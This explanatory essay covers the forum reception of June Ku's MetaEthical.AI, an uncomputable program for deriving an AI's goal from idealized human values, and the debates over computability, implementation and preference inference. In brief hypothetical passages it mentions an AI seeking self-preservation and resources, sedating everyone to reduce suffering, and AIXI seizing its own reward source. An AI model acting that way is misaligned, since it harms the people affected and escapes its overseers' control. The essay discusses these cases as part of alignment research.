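# Reception and criticism of June Ku's MetaEthical.AI on LessWrong

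## What MetaEthical.AI proposes and how Ku presented it

MetaEthical.AI is a computer program in which June Ku tries to define a goal for artificial intelligence (AI). No existing computer could run it. Ku wrote it to specify exactly how an AI that knew enough about human brains could work out what people would value if they reasoned better by their own standards, and then rank outcomes by those values. Between 2019 and 2021, Ku presented it in three posts on LessWrong, an internet forum where people have long discussed the dangers of advanced AI. Only a few readers replied, but they raised central questions: whether anyone could compute such a goal, whether a program could find values in a brain, and whether idealizing those values gives a single answer.

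The project draws on two branches of philosophy, metaethics and metasemantics. Metaethics is the study of what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true. Whether moral facts exist is a metaethical question, unlike the ordinary moral question of whether to rob a bank and give the money to the poor, an example from LessWrong's *Metaethics*. Metasemantics is the study of what makes a thought or word mean what it does. Hambly and Yeo's *Against Metasemantics-First Moral Epistemology* describes metasemantic theories of morality as explanations of how our moral thought and talk come to be about certain properties. Ku needs both fields because an AI must establish which brain states are values, and what in the world those values concern, before it can act on human values.

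### Why not write the rules down?

Ku (2019), in *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, started from views common around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, two organizations that worked on the risks of advanced AI. On these views, human-level AI may arrive within the century or much sooner, and could then improve itself until it far exceeded human intelligence. With almost any final goal, such a system would seek to persist and gain resources, and its greater intelligence would not automatically make it more ethical. Ku did not argue for these views, and thought that readers who rejected all of them could still find the theory interesting as philosophy.

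Ku wrote that human values have a great deal of hidden complexity, and that a goal that misses just one dimension of them can lead to very undesirable outcomes. For example, a powerful AI instructed to reduce suffering, with no mention of freedom, might sedate everyone. A longer list of rules could still omit something else important. Ku therefore proposed giving the AI an account of what makes something a person's considered value and letting it find the principles from there. The drawback is that a mistake in the account would affect every principle the AI derived from it, whereas a mistake in a list may affect only one rule.

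The idea had predecessors. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field, proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) in 2004. Under CEV, an AI would predict what an idealized version of humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster", as quoted in LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, and act on that prediction instead of on what people tell it to do. Luke Muehlhauser's later series of posts, *No-Nonsense Metaethics*, came closer to Ku's method. As LessWrong summarizes it, Muehlhauser contrasted "austere" metaethics, which can pick the right action only after someone defines "right", with "empathic" metaethics, which examines a person's cognitive algorithms to find out what that person means by the word. Neither author had written a program to carry out this examination, which is what Ku set out to do.

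Ku summarized the result as "AIXI for Friendliness". AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) describes it as Bayes-optimal, meaning it always picks the actions with the highest expected reward, given its initial beliefs and everything it has observed since. Its initial beliefs cover every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, with more weight on simpler ones. No real computer can do this, but the definition gives researchers an exact object to reason about. It doesn't address whether the reward is worth pursuing. "Friendliness" is Yudkowsky's word for the property of an AI that reliably benefits humanity, so the slogan implies a definition of a good goal that is as exact as Hutter's definition of intelligence and, like his, ignores limits on computing power.

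### From a brain to a goal

Ku's most readable account of the procedure is the outline that accompanied *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* (2019). In an illustrative example that is not Ku's, a shopper named Dana is choosing between two boxes of eggs. The cheaper eggs come from caged hens, and the more expensive ones come from hens that live outdoors. Dana takes the cheaper box.

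The program begins with a model of the world and a model of each adult human brain. Each is a causal Markov model, a mathematical description of states that cause later states. From each one, the program generates a causal model in the sense of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which covers both what happens and what would happen if someone changed one of the variables. In Dana's case, it includes the shop, the hens, the activity of every neuron, and what those neurons would have done if someone had switched the price tags. The model does not yet contain any wants or beliefs.

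In the second step, the program searches for a decision algorithm that describes each brain in terms of beliefs, preferences and choices. An implementation function maps brain states to states of this algorithm. To pass a consistency check, letting the brain run and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating first and then letting the algorithm run. Many descriptions might pass, so Ku adds further tests, including how well the algorithm compresses the brain's behavior and how coherent and rational it makes the person look. One pattern in Dana's brain now counts as a belief that both kinds of egg taste the same, and another as a preference for spending less. The program also finds higher-order decision criteria, the standards by which a person decides what to value or how to decide. Suppose one of Dana's is that suffering should not count for less merely because it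 happens out of sight.

So far the program has only what Ku calls the syntax of Dana's thoughts, which is their structure but not what they refer to. To work that out, Ku starts from sense data, which refer to their own occurrence, and builds everything else from logical and causal combinations of them. Dana's concept of a hen might be "whatever causes this pattern of sights and clucking". The program also has a model of the world, so it can look up what causes the pattern and find the hens, including the caged ones that Dana has never seen.

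The next step is to idealize the brain's values into a rational utility function, which consists of the values its decision algorithm would reach if it decided better by its own criteria and nothing else distorted its values. Ku's final version simulates every possible continuation of the person's thinking and weights each one by how well its conclusions satisfy the person's higher-order criteria, how likely it is, and its agential identity, which measures how far the simulated future self still represents the original person. In one continuation, Dana reads about battery cages, applies the standard about unseen suffering, and comes to care about the hens. In another, a catchy advertisement makes Dana fond of the cheap brand. The first continuation gets a large weight and the second a small one, because the advertisement changed Dana's values by mere association, without any use of the standard.

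The last step combines different people's values. Dana's values are still in Dana's own mental vocabulary, so the program first translates them into the events in the world that they refer to. Ku calls the result an extensional utility function. A neighbor may think about hens in different terms, but after the translation both sets of values concern the same birds. A social welfare function then merges everyone's values into one ranking of outcomes, which becomes the AI's goal. Ku compares this merging to choosing a center of gravity. If the neighbor, after equally good reflection, still cares most about affordable food, the compromise might rank cheap eggs from uncaged hens highest.

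Without the details, the whole construction fits on one line (the notation is not Ku's):

goal = W( E(R(D(b))) for every brain b )

Here D finds the decision algorithm of brain b, R derives the rational utility function, E translates it into events in the world, and W is the social welfare function. A social welfare function is also used inside R to merge the values of Dana's many possible future selves before anyone else's values enter, which is why Ku spoke of a "parliamentary procedure" within a single mind. The formula contains no moral rule about hens or prices, but ethics enters through W because somebody has to choose what counts as a fair compromise, among people and among one person's possible selves.

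Ku stated two assumptions at the outset. The first is unlimited computation, which the program needs to examine a brain's responses to all possible inputs and to simulate every continuation. The second is a causal model that describes the whole world, including every adult's brain, in complete low-level detail. Ku usually imagined an oracle supplying this model, but told a commenter that whole brain emulations, which are detailed simulations of particular brains, would probably work too. The assumptions let Ku focus on the philosophy and leave the engineering aside. Ku doubted that our civilization would get philosophy right but thought it good at well-defined technical problems, and hoped to have turned a philosophical problem into a technical one. The earliest commenters doubted that anything practical could be based on these assumptions.

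### Three posts in nineteen months

When the first post appeared on 8 October 2019, anyone who wanted the details had to read code. Ku had written the theory in setlX, a little-known programming language based on set theory, with philosophical comments among the procedures. A list of key concepts appeared beside the code, and each use of a procedure linked to its definition. Under the heading "An Apology", Ku conceded that an ideal version would have justified every step to the standards of analytic philosophy, related it to the existing literature, and set the formulas in proper mathematical type with diagrams. But Ku had long experience of programming and little of writing mathematics, and setlX had a compiler that could check for bugs. Ku admitted to having worked much more on solving the problem than on communicating the solution.

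Six comments followed, three by Ku and three apparently by two other people. One liked "the intention and spirit" of the project but did not yet understand how it worked in enough detail to evaluate it further, and looked forward to a fuller explanation. The other called it important work but expected to find functions in it that nobody knows how to compute, and cited two of the English comments in the program as evidence. Neither disputed how any particular step was supposed to work.

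Six comments was not unusual for a technical post, so setlX may not be the reason for the small number of replies. In LessWrong's listing of that week's posts, a piece on real-world agents that johnswentworth published the same day has four comments. A post by Gordon Seidoh Worley a day later, which proposed the minimization of prediction error as a foundation for human values, has 42, so some readers on the forum were willing to argue at length about theories of value. Worley wrote in prose, which may account for part of the difference, but two posts are too few to show how much.

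By 24 November Ku had a more readable version, the outline, and returned to the first thread to tell the commenter who had been unable to evaluate the code. The outline was about 4,800 words of English under nested headings that readers could open and close. Ku called it unpolished and released it before a question session with the AI and Philosophy working group at the University of California, Berkeley. The session was announced in the second post for 4 December 2019, and Ku planned to make a few introductory remarks and spend most of an hour on questions.

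The second post also drew six comments, again three from Ku and three from others, probably two people. These comments were much more specific. One commenter questioned the outline's one-sentence definition of the rational utility function, pressing Ku over two rounds on how the program could tell a distortion from a genuine value. Another noticed that the social welfare function could rank outcomes but not gambles between them, and Ku agreed that the definition would have to change. Nobody had reported that gap in the weeks when the code was the only full statement of the theory, but readers could find it in the outline without knowing setlX.

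Ku posted *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong* on 29 April 2021. In the talk, Ku left out most of the technical detail and tried to convey the intuitions behind it. Ku thanked Armstrong and the AI Safety Reading Group, which met over Skype to discuss articles, sometimes with guests. Armstrong was a well-matched questioner because he had his own research agenda on synthesizing a person's preferences, which the group had earlier invited him to present. The theory was essentially unchanged, and Ku reused the abstract of the 2019 post word for word.

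Seven comments followed, three by Ku and four apparently by two other people. One of the two asked how the design compared with an earlier proposal by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that makes fewer metaethical commitments. The other had looked at Ku's proposal before and now found it more interesting. The commenter attributed this partly to small changes Ku seemed to have made, but mainly to having become "a lot more amenable" to this genre of work.

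## Whether the goal function can be computed, and what use it is if it cannot

Both commenters under *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* doubted that anyone could use Ku's program in practice, but for different reasons. One, whom the other calls Gordon (presumably Gordon Seidoh Worley), thought that assuming unlimited computation and a complete causal model of the world made the approach "practically unworkable", like AIXI, though it might also serve, like AIXI, as a model of the ideal. The other expected problems with the program's functions for computations "that we don't know how to do", such as "map each brain to its rational self's values", and asked how many scientific breakthroughs we would need before we could do that.

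Ku responded by challenging the commenter to point to a specific function in the code that nobody knows how to compute. Ku knew of only one uncomputable part, Kolmogorov complexity, and thought some finite approximation could replace it. Ku wrote that the rest should be computable, though its complexity might be "super-duper exponentially exponential". The commenter responded by quoting two code comments from the program's main procedure, one about finding the decision algorithm that each brain implements and the other about mapping each brain to its rational values.

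The discussion mixes three questions: whether every step is defined, whether a computer with unlimited time and memory could carry out the steps, and whether a real computer could. Ku's challenge was about the first two and Gordon's objection was about the third, so both could be right.

### Does every step have a definition?

Naming a part of a program can hide the fact that nobody knows how to write it. *Unbounded analysis*, an essay apparently by Yudkowsky about programs that need impossible amounts of computing power, includes a story about a programmer who builds a chess program around the "ideal goodness" of each move. The programmer writes the code that displays the board and reads the opponent's moves, uses random numbers as a placeholder for goodness, and finds out only at the end that nobody knows how to calculate it. *Unbounded analysis* proposes asking whether someone could write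 code that would run on an impossibly large computer, without an unexplained oracle to supply the hard part. "Map each brain to its rational self's values" does look like a module for ideal goodness.

But the lines the commenter quoted are English summaries with procedures beneath them. Ku explained that a function named "implemented_by" matches each brain with a decision algorithm, and that the program works out both the algorithm and the rational values from the brain's responses to all possible inputs. Writing that down requires no scientific breakthrough, and a machine with enough time could go through the inputs one by one. Ku's reply therefore succeeds against the two examples, and the commenter named no underlying procedure that lacked a definition. Ku's oracle also assumes less than an oracle of move goodness, because it supplies only physical facts and leaves the program to find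 the values.

The commenter then asked whether Ku was assuming whole brain emulations of a few mature people, with their algorithms and values defined by how the emulations respond to sequences of inputs. Ku replied, "Yeah, more or less." Emulations would make the oracle less mysterious, since researchers could restart an emulation from the same state and give it different inputs. But they would replace only half of the oracle, because the world model is a separate input to Ku's main function. Without that model, the program could not determine that the concept of a hen in the mind of Dana, the shopper choosing eggs, refers to hens.

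Ku had less evidence that the definitions were free of mistakes. Early on, components that seemed straightforward often turned out to need more philosophical progress. Over time the gaps shrank to technical details, until Ku no longer found even those. Ku then began writing automated tests, which uncovered more bugs, mostly minor. About 42% of the procedures had a test at the time of the exchange. Ku admitted that these tests generally covered the easier functions and simpler cases, because current machines are poorly suited to testing a program that assumes unlimited computing power. Ku thought a better testing framework might help. For example, a tester could replace the search for a decision algorithm with a stand-in that always returns the same answer, then check the procedures that use that answer.

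Ku expected the remaining bugs to be fairly minor too. The 42% figure is weak support for that, since the hardest procedures are the ones without tests. Tests also cannot catch mistakes in what the author intended the program to do. The missing ranking of gambles was a mistake of this kind, which a reader noticed.

### The part Ku called uncomputable

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity because a short loop can print them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity, since no program much shorter than the list will reproduce it. Ku's search for a decision algorithm needs a measure like this. In *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, one test of a candidate algorithm is how well it compresses the brain's causal transition function,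 the rule that leads from each brain state to the next.

No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every string. If one could, a search program could use it to go through all strings in order, stop at the first with a complexity of at least a million bits, and print it. The search program might need 5,000 bits of code, plus about 20 bits to store the number one million. A program of roughly 5,020 bits would then print a string that no program shorter than a million bits can print, which is a contradiction. *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (Vitányi, 2020) gives the general proof. For any threshold of m bits, the argument leads to m ≤ log m + c, where c is a constant, and that is false once m is large enough.

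Ku was right that a finite approximation exists. Vitányi describes one in which a computer runs every program up to about the length of the string for a fixed number of steps and records the length of the shortest one that prints the string. As the number of steps increases, this estimate never rises, and it eventually reaches the true value. But there is no general way to tell when it has, because such a test would make the complexity computable. For any fixed number of steps, the estimate is still too high for infinitely many strings. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) calls the procedure "excessively slow" and not practically useful.

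Leike and Hutter (2015), though, hold in *On the Computability of AIXI* that a definition of a perfect agent must allow at least this kind of approximation, called limit computability, if it is to guide practical research. A definition is limit computable if an ordinary program could produce a series of preliminary answers that approaches the correct one. They proved that AIXI fails this test but that a modified version, which takes nearly optimal actions, passes. Ku's goal function may also pass. If Kolmogorov complexity really is its only uncomputable part, and there are finitely many candidate algorithms and continuations, the estimates for all the candidates eventually stop changing, and so does the choice among them. The number of continuations is finite only if someone limits how long they can run.

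Until the estimates settle, a small error in them can have a large effect, because the program uses the scores to pick a single algorithm and everything it concludes about a person's values depends on that choice. Suppose algorithm A treats Dana's purchase of the cheap eggs as a settled preference and lets the program describe Dana's brain in 900 bits, while algorithm B treats the purchase as a lapse and needs 950. If an approximation gives 1,100 bits for A and 1,050 for B, the program wrongly picks B. Ku's other tests, such as coherence and rationality, might prevent the mistake, but not if A and B do equally well on them.

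How often approximations disagree depends on the data. *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection* (2025) estimated the complexity of image datasets by compressing them into PNG files, then repeated the measurement with four other methods, including zip. The rank correlations were about 0.80 to 0.95, where 1 means the methods put the datasets in the same order. This agreement is good enough for comparing datasets, but Ku needs the right candidate to come first.

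The methods could also all be wrong in the same way. According to *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022), ordinary compressors give reasonable estimates for data from computationally simple systems but poor ones for data from systems with high computational capacity. Such compressors find no pattern in the digits of π, for example, though a short program can print them. A brain that can plan and do arithmetic seems closer to the second kind of system. Vitányi is more hopeful about natural data, but he assumes that its regularities are mainly ones a good compressor finds. Ku did not argue in the thread that this holds for brains.

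Even an exact calculation would involve an arbitrary choice, because the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, point out that changing the language shifts complexities by at most a constant, but that the constant can be arbitrarily large. Someone could design a language in which a favored account of a person's values has the code "0" and every rival account has an extremely long one. Ku's definition therefore needs an answer to the long-standing open problem of which languages count as reasonable.

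### How large the search is

A toy count (not Ku's) shows what "exponentially exponential" means. A brain of n units, each on or off, has 2^n possible states. An implementation function assigns each of these to a state of a decision algorithm. If the algorithm has just two states, "buy the cheap eggs" and "buy the expensive eggs", a brute-force search has 2^(2^n) mappings to try. The last column assumes a computer that checks 10^18 mappings per second.

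| Units in the brain | Brain states | Possible mappings | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 2^8 = 256 | less than a nanosecond |
| 5 | 32 | 2^32, about 4.3 billion | about 4 nanoseconds |
| 6 | 64 | 2^64, about 1.8 × 10^19 | about 18 seconds |
| 7 | 128 | 2^128, about 3.4 × 10^38 | about 11 trillion years |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2^1024, about 1.8 × 10^308 | about 6 × 10^282 years |

Going from six units to seven increases the search time from 18 seconds to 11 trillion years, and a human brain has tens of billions of neurons, so faster computers would barely help. Besides the search, the program has to simulate every continuation, which means considering every sequence of inputs. Even a single yes-or-no input at each moment gives about 10^30 histories after 100 moments.

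These numbers describe the most naive way to find the answer, which Ku's definition does not require. Most of the mappings would fail the consistency check, and a clever search might never generate them. Gordon was right about the program as written. That does not rule out a shorter way to reach the same answer, though Ku did not offer one.

### What an unrunnable ideal is good for

The commenter who doubted the individual functions still thought that "even a schema for friendly AI has great value". Ku liked the word "schema" and had often thought of the project as a scaffold. A reader who disagreed with one component could perhaps substitute a different philosophical theory, and even a version with every component replaced might still resemble the original in some ways. Ku hoped that this would be "more like replacing Newtonian mechanics than phlogiston". Engineers still use Newton's laws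 as an approximation, whereas chemists abandoned the idea of phlogiston, a substance that burning was supposed to release.

A part is harder to replace when other parts depend on it. Someone could change the final social welfare function without changing the earlier steps. But the idealization step works on higher-order criteria, so anyone who adopted a theory of decision-making without them would have to rebuild much of the rest.

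Chess is the best precedent for an ideal that nobody can run. As *Unbounded analysis* recounts, Edgar Allan Poe argued in the 1830s that no arrangement of gears could ever play chess, because one move does not necessarily follow from another. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching every possible continuation of the game. No computer could finish the search, but the description showed that playing chess could be treated as a search problem. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 47 years later, after several new ideas about how to search less.

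An exact definition also helps critics. *Unbounded analysis* gives the example of AIXI. Because Hutter had defined it completely, critics could show that it would try to take over the source of its own rewards, and nobody could reply that they had misread the definition.

johnswentworth (2020), in *Infinite Data/Compute Arguments in Alignment*, gives a more general defense. Computing power and data are becoming cheaper, so researchers should look for the problems that would remain even with unlimited amounts of both. Any solution to the real problem would also solve the version without those limits, so if nobody can solve even that version, the difficulty lies elsewhere. By this reasoning Ku's assumptions are useful even to people who reject Ku's answers. If two philosophers who have a perfect model of Dana's brain still disagree about which of Dana's changes of mind are distortions, better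 hardware will not settle the matter.

The comparison with chess is weaker for building the practical version. Chess programmers could tell whether a shortcut worked by playing games and counting wins. Nobody can run Ku's ideal on even one human brain, so nobody can check an approximation against it, including a guess about Dana's considered values. In the thread under *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong*, Ku wrote that an "eventual scaled down version" of the AI would use heuristics and approximations, but that it needed an accurate concept of what they were supposed to approximate. That is a good reason to write the definition first, since without one it is unclear what would make a heuristic wrong, but the definition doesn't provide a way to measure how wrong a heuristic is.

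Later writers on the forums have mostly praised the project's ambition. One commenter called it the most sophisticated sketch of a human-friendly AI they had seen, and ranked it as a milestone alongside CEV and Christiano's 2016 work on amplifying an AI's capabilities while keeping it aligned. The commenter was sure that someone could build a bounded version with heuristic models, but did not explain how. Some twenty years after CEV, a commenter described Ku's project as arguably the most serious attempt to develop that idea in detail. This commenter had once considered Ku, Vanessa Kosoy and Tamsin Leake the heirs of CEV, and still thought they deserved priority, though as part of a longer list.

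The project also appears in a list of proposals for "formal alignment", in which researchers first write down a mathematical goal that would lead to good outcomes if an AI pursued it, and then build an AI that pursues it. The list's compiler liked this approach because whether such a goal was good would not depend on how capable the AI became. The compiler summarized Ku's proposal as "describing ethics directly", but was not certain that this was right. None of these writers worked through a particular procedure to check whether it was correct.

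By July 2026, almost seven years after the first post, Ku had not published a scaled-down version in any LessWrong post or comment.

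## Whether beliefs and values can be read off a brain

With unlimited computing power, Ku's program could examine every possible description of a brain, but it would still need a way to choose between them, because two descriptions can match the same brain and attribute different desires to the person. *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* lists the tests Ku uses.

The consistency check comes first. Let s be a brain state, T the brain's next step, A the next step of the decision algorithm, and f the implementation function. In this notation, which is not Ku's, the check is:

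f(T(s)) = A(f(s)) for every s

Suppose Dana, the shopper from the egg example, is in a café, and f translates Dana's current brain state as "prefers tea and believes there is tea". The algorithm's next step is to choose tea. The mapping passes only if Dana's brain then reaches a state that f translates as "chooses tea", and only if the brain and the algorithm match in this way starting from every other state the brain could be in.

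Four more tests compare the algorithms that pass:

- Compression: the algorithm should give a short description of how the brain gets from each state to the next.
- Probabilistic coherence: its beliefs should obey the laws of probability and fit its picture of causes. If Dana believes that coffee causes sleepless nights, Dana should expect a worse night after drinking it.
- Instrumental rationality: its choices should serve its preferences, and its decisions about what to value should serve its higher-order criteria.
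- Ambition: it should explain as much as possible, instead of leaving most of what the brain does to reflex or accident.

Coherence and instrumental rationality together amount to charity. In a separate discussion about consciousness, Ku defended charity by arguing that anyone who could read much of what a person says as true needs a strong reason to treat almost all of it as false.

### When a physical system runs an algorithm

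Ku takes the idea behind the consistency check from the philosopher David Chalmers's reply to Hilary Putnam, who argued that any ordinary object runs every simple program. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), Chalmers explains Putnam's argument with a rock that goes through seven physically different stages between 12:00 and 12:07. If we label the odd-numbered stages "A" and the even-numbered ones "B", the rock has apparently run a program that alternates between A and B. We could just as easily label them "wants tea" and "chooses tea".

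Chalmers objected that these labels only describe what happened in those seven minutes. To run a program, a system must also be such that it would make the right transitions in different surroundings and from states it never enters. Ku's program can check this because its causal models cover what would happen if someone changed a variable.

But the stricter requirement is still too easy to meet. Chalmers proved that any object containing a reliable clock and a dial that stays wherever someone sets it runs every finite program that takes no inputs. So he turned to programs whose states have many components, each of which must correspond to a separate part of the physical system. *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (Chalmers 2012) considers one with 1,000 components that can each take ten values. A system that runs it has to get at least 10^1000 transitions right, and the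 chance that an arbitrary set of physical states would do so is less than one in (10^1000)^(10^1000). A rock would be similarly unlikely to run a decision algorithm with beliefs and preferences about thousands of things.

A brain may run more than one algorithm. Chalmers noted that the computer on his desk was running a text editor, a clock program and various parts of each, and wrote that there is "no canonical mapping" from an object to the computation it performs. Ku can use his theory to determine whether a brain runs a given decision algorithm, but not which of several algorithms contains the person's values.

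To choose among them, Ku adds Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means treating a system as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want, and predicting that it will act accordingly. Ku's charity tests use this idea to score algorithms. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong points out that Dennett takes the stance to predict behavior, whereas an AI that is supposed to satisfy people's preferences has to find out what they are. Two accounts of a person's preferences can predict behavior equally well but lead the AI to opposite actions.

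### Tea eight times out of ten

Suppose Dana picks tea over coffee eight times out of ten. A common model of imperfect choice makes the probability of each option proportional to the exponential of its value. Let d be how much more Dana values tea than coffee, and β how reliably Dana acts on that difference. Then:

P(tea) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βd))

This equals 0.8 whenever βd is about 1.39. With β = 1 and d = 1.39, Dana prefers tea and sometimes chooses coffee by mistake. With β = −1 and d = −1.39, Dana prefers coffee but tends to choose against that preference. Or Dana may have no preference, only a habit that produces tea eight times in ten. All three accounts predict Dana's orders equally well, but a friend buying Dana a present needs to know which is true.

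Armstrong and Mindermann proved that this problem is general. They wrote two years before Ku's first post and considered only behavior, not the structure of brains. They split a person into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. Any reward function fits any behavior, because we can always pair it with a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behavior. More observations don't help, because they already assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

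Preferring the simplest account does not single out the sensible one. Turning "likes tea and errs" into "likes coffee and chooses perversely" takes only two minus signs, one on the reward and one on the planner, so the two are about equally simple. Other implausible accounts are probably simpler than the sensible one. These include the habit account and the account that Dana never errs, and wanted tea on exactly the eight occasions when Dana chose it and coffee on the other two.

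The sensible account is longer because it has to specify when and how Dana goes wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann supported this claim with evidence from psychology, not a proof. In one experiment, the amount people were willing to pay for goods changed with the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to state the size of every such bias.

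The ambiguity can lead to large losses. If an AI knows nothing about the reward function, then whatever it does, its loss will be at least half of the worst possible loss under some possible reward function. Suppose such an AI stocks Dana's kitchen. It may be completely wrong if it buys only tea, and it is sure to be half wrong if it buys equal amounts of tea and coffee.

Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that an AI needs "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about what people value or how rational they are that it cannot get from observation. Charity is an assumption of this kind, so their result does not refute Ku's proposal. It does mean that compression could not have done the job alone. Ku's other tests treat the four accounts of Dana differently:

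| Account | What Dana wants | How Dana chooses | How Ku's tests apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-prone | Tea | Usually picks the preferred drink | Loses a little on instrumental rationality |
| Perverse | Coffee | Usually picks the worse drink | Loses heavily on instrumental rationality |
| Habitual | Neither in particular | Follows a routine | Loses on ambition |
| Never errs | Tea eight times, coffee twice | Always picks the preferred drink | Perfect on instrumental rationality, may lose on compression |

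Looking inside the brain doesn't rule out the perverse account. A very simple brain might compute a number for each drink and pick the drink with the larger number. An implementation function can translate these numbers as strengths of preference, or it can reverse their signs, so that the brain counts as picking the drink it likes less. Both translations pass the consistency check, because the brain does the same thing under either. Here Ku does need charity to choose between them, and it selects the sensible one.

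Charity does less to rule out the account on which Dana never errs, since that account makes Dana look more rational than the sensible one does. Evidence from the brain might help. Suppose that on both coffee days a noise interrupted Dana's comparison of the drinks while the number for tea stayed high. An implementation function on which Dana wanted coffee would have to treat the noise as a change in preference, which would probably make the description longer.

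The program then has to weigh a shorter description against a more rational-looking Dana. In the summary, Ku says to pick the algorithm that "best satisfies these desiderata", but gives no weights for them. Suppose, for example, that the account without errors needs 10 more bits but scores 1.0 on rationality, while the error-prone account scores 0.8. If a full point of rationality is worth w bits, the 0.2 advantage outweighs the 10 extra bits only when w is more than 50. Whether Dana made two mistakes or none would depend on a weight that nobody has justified.

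That number would be hard to get from common sense. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about the rational choice in a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

The ambition test has a different weakness. It counts against the habitual account even if Dana really does reach for tea out of habit. In that case, it would push the program to attribute a preference to her that she doesn't have.

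Armstrong has suggested a different assumption in *Humans interpreting humans*, which proposes treating one person's model of another as evidence about the second person's preferences and rationality. If Dana's friends all say that Dana ordered coffee by mistake, that counts in favor of the error-prone account. Armstrong admits that such judgments vary between cultures and individuals, and even within one person. He also asked Ku questions at the 2021 talk. Ku's post includes thanks for the questions but does not describe them.

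### Are preferences in the brain or in our model of it?

In the thread under the talk, a commenter doubted that the AI should read preferences from the brain. The commenter suggested inferring them from all kinds of data about people, and trying to predict only "human-scale" facts, such as which drink Dana orders, instead of every detail of Dana's behavior. Preferences would then be parts of our model of a person, not things inside the person. The commenter also asked whether the AI could work out people's values while building its model of the world, instead of finding the values first and fitting them in later.

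Ku had no objection to using such data in practice, but suspected a deeper worry that beliefs and desires aren't real because only microscopic physical states exist. Ku replied as a functionalist, someone who thinks a physical state is a belief or desire if it plays the right role. If states in Dana's brain play the role of wanting tea, Dana's desire for tea is real, even though it consists only of physical states.

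The commenter didn't think they disagreed much, but asked what playing the right role means when people's desires concern the world outside their heads. In a simple thermostat, a metal spring bends with the temperature and opens or closes a switch. Suppose two identical thermostats both close the switch when it gets cold, but one turns on a heater and the other turns on an air conditioner. Someone who examined only the springs and switches couldn't discover this difference or tell whether the two thermostats were working against each other.

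The commenter thought the same applied to people. If a new superintelligence first met a human whose brain was receiving artificial pleasure, it might conclude that humans value pleasurable brain states. If it first met humans in their ancestral environment, it might conclude that they value nutritious food and healthy babies, even though the brains would be basically the same.

Ku answered that a system can refer to more than its own sensory states if it reasons in the right way, for example by following the rules of Pearl's causal models. The test is whether a thought about "the cause of this and that sensory state" explains the brain's workings and behavior better than a thought about the sensory state alone.

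Ku thought the commenter was assuming a causal theory of reference, on which a term refers to something because of its causal connection to that thing. Ku's own view is neo-descriptivist, on which a term refers to whatever fits a description the thinker associates with it. Ku illustrated the difference with the phrases "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney". These may refer to the same animals, but they differ in meaning, because they would refer to different groups in a world where some animals had hearts but no kidneys. The phrases therefore have different intensions, where an intension is roughly the rule that gives a phrase's reference in each possible world.

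On Ku's view, a thought's intension depends only on the brain, while its reference also depends on the world. This mostly resolves the thermostat case. If each thermostat could think about "whatever my switch turns on", their thoughts would have the same intension, but one would refer to a heater and the other to an air conditioner. Ku's program would first use the brain to work out the intensions. It would then find the difference when it looked up the references in its model of the world, which it does before comparing different people's values.

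The commenter replied that the disagreement was not about causal theories, and gave the example of Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that knows every physical fact and can calculate what happens next. The demon could predict which button a person will press better than any psychologist, without mentioning wants or beliefs. So the commenter responded to Ku's claim that attributing a certain thought to a brain gives a "better explanation" by asking, "better explanation for whom?" The commenter would want to tell the demon to "model me according to my own standards for intentionality".

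Ku did not reply in the thread and, by July 2026, had not addressed the question in any other comment on the forum. Ku could reply that the explanation is better by the program's tests, no matter who uses it. Even the demon could compare the lengths of two descriptions, although it would need neither to make predictions. But this doesn't explain why these tests, weighted in a particular way, are the right way to find out what Dana wants.

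Like the commenter, *Goodhart*, a post that does not discuss Ku, argues that inferring preferences requires choosing a model of ourselves, and that the choice should come from learning how humans want to be modeled. This approach has difficulties too. An AI could ask Dana whether the two coffees were mistakes, but to understand the answer it would already need some idea of what Dana's words mean and whether Dana is being sincere. It has to start with an interpretation that Dana has not yet approved, and charity seems a reasonable basis for one. Ku's tests could supply that first interpretation, and Dana's own standards could then correct it. Ku did not propose this combination in the thread.

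### What people mean to refer to

Elsewhere on the forum, someone who had spent about an hour on the project asked whether anybody had reviewed it. One of this person's two doubts about how the program connects thoughts to the world was that it didn't seem to explain where its models come from. Ku does take the models as given, but said in the 2019 discussion that, instead of the oracle, the program might use a world model the AI had already inferred.

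The commenter's other doubt was about people whose picture of the world is wrong. The program seemed to look for whatever in the world best matches the structure of a person's thoughts, but the closest match might not be what the person wants to refer to. The commenter had noticed something about mean squared error in the code, which might allow for imperfect matches, but couldn't work out what it did. One person replied, but only to say that the questions were outside their expertise.

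Suppose Dana hears scratching in the attic, believes a former owner's ghost is making it, and wants the ghost left in peace. A squirrel is making the noise. If Dana's concept of the ghost is "whatever causes the scratching", it refers to the squirrel, and an AI that respects Dana's wish will leave the squirrel alone. If the concept also requires a dead person, it refers to nothing, and the AI can have the squirrel removed. Ku's principle of charity favors interpretations on which people are often right, which might be a reason to choose the first one. But after learning about the squirrel, Dana might say the wish didn't apply to it.

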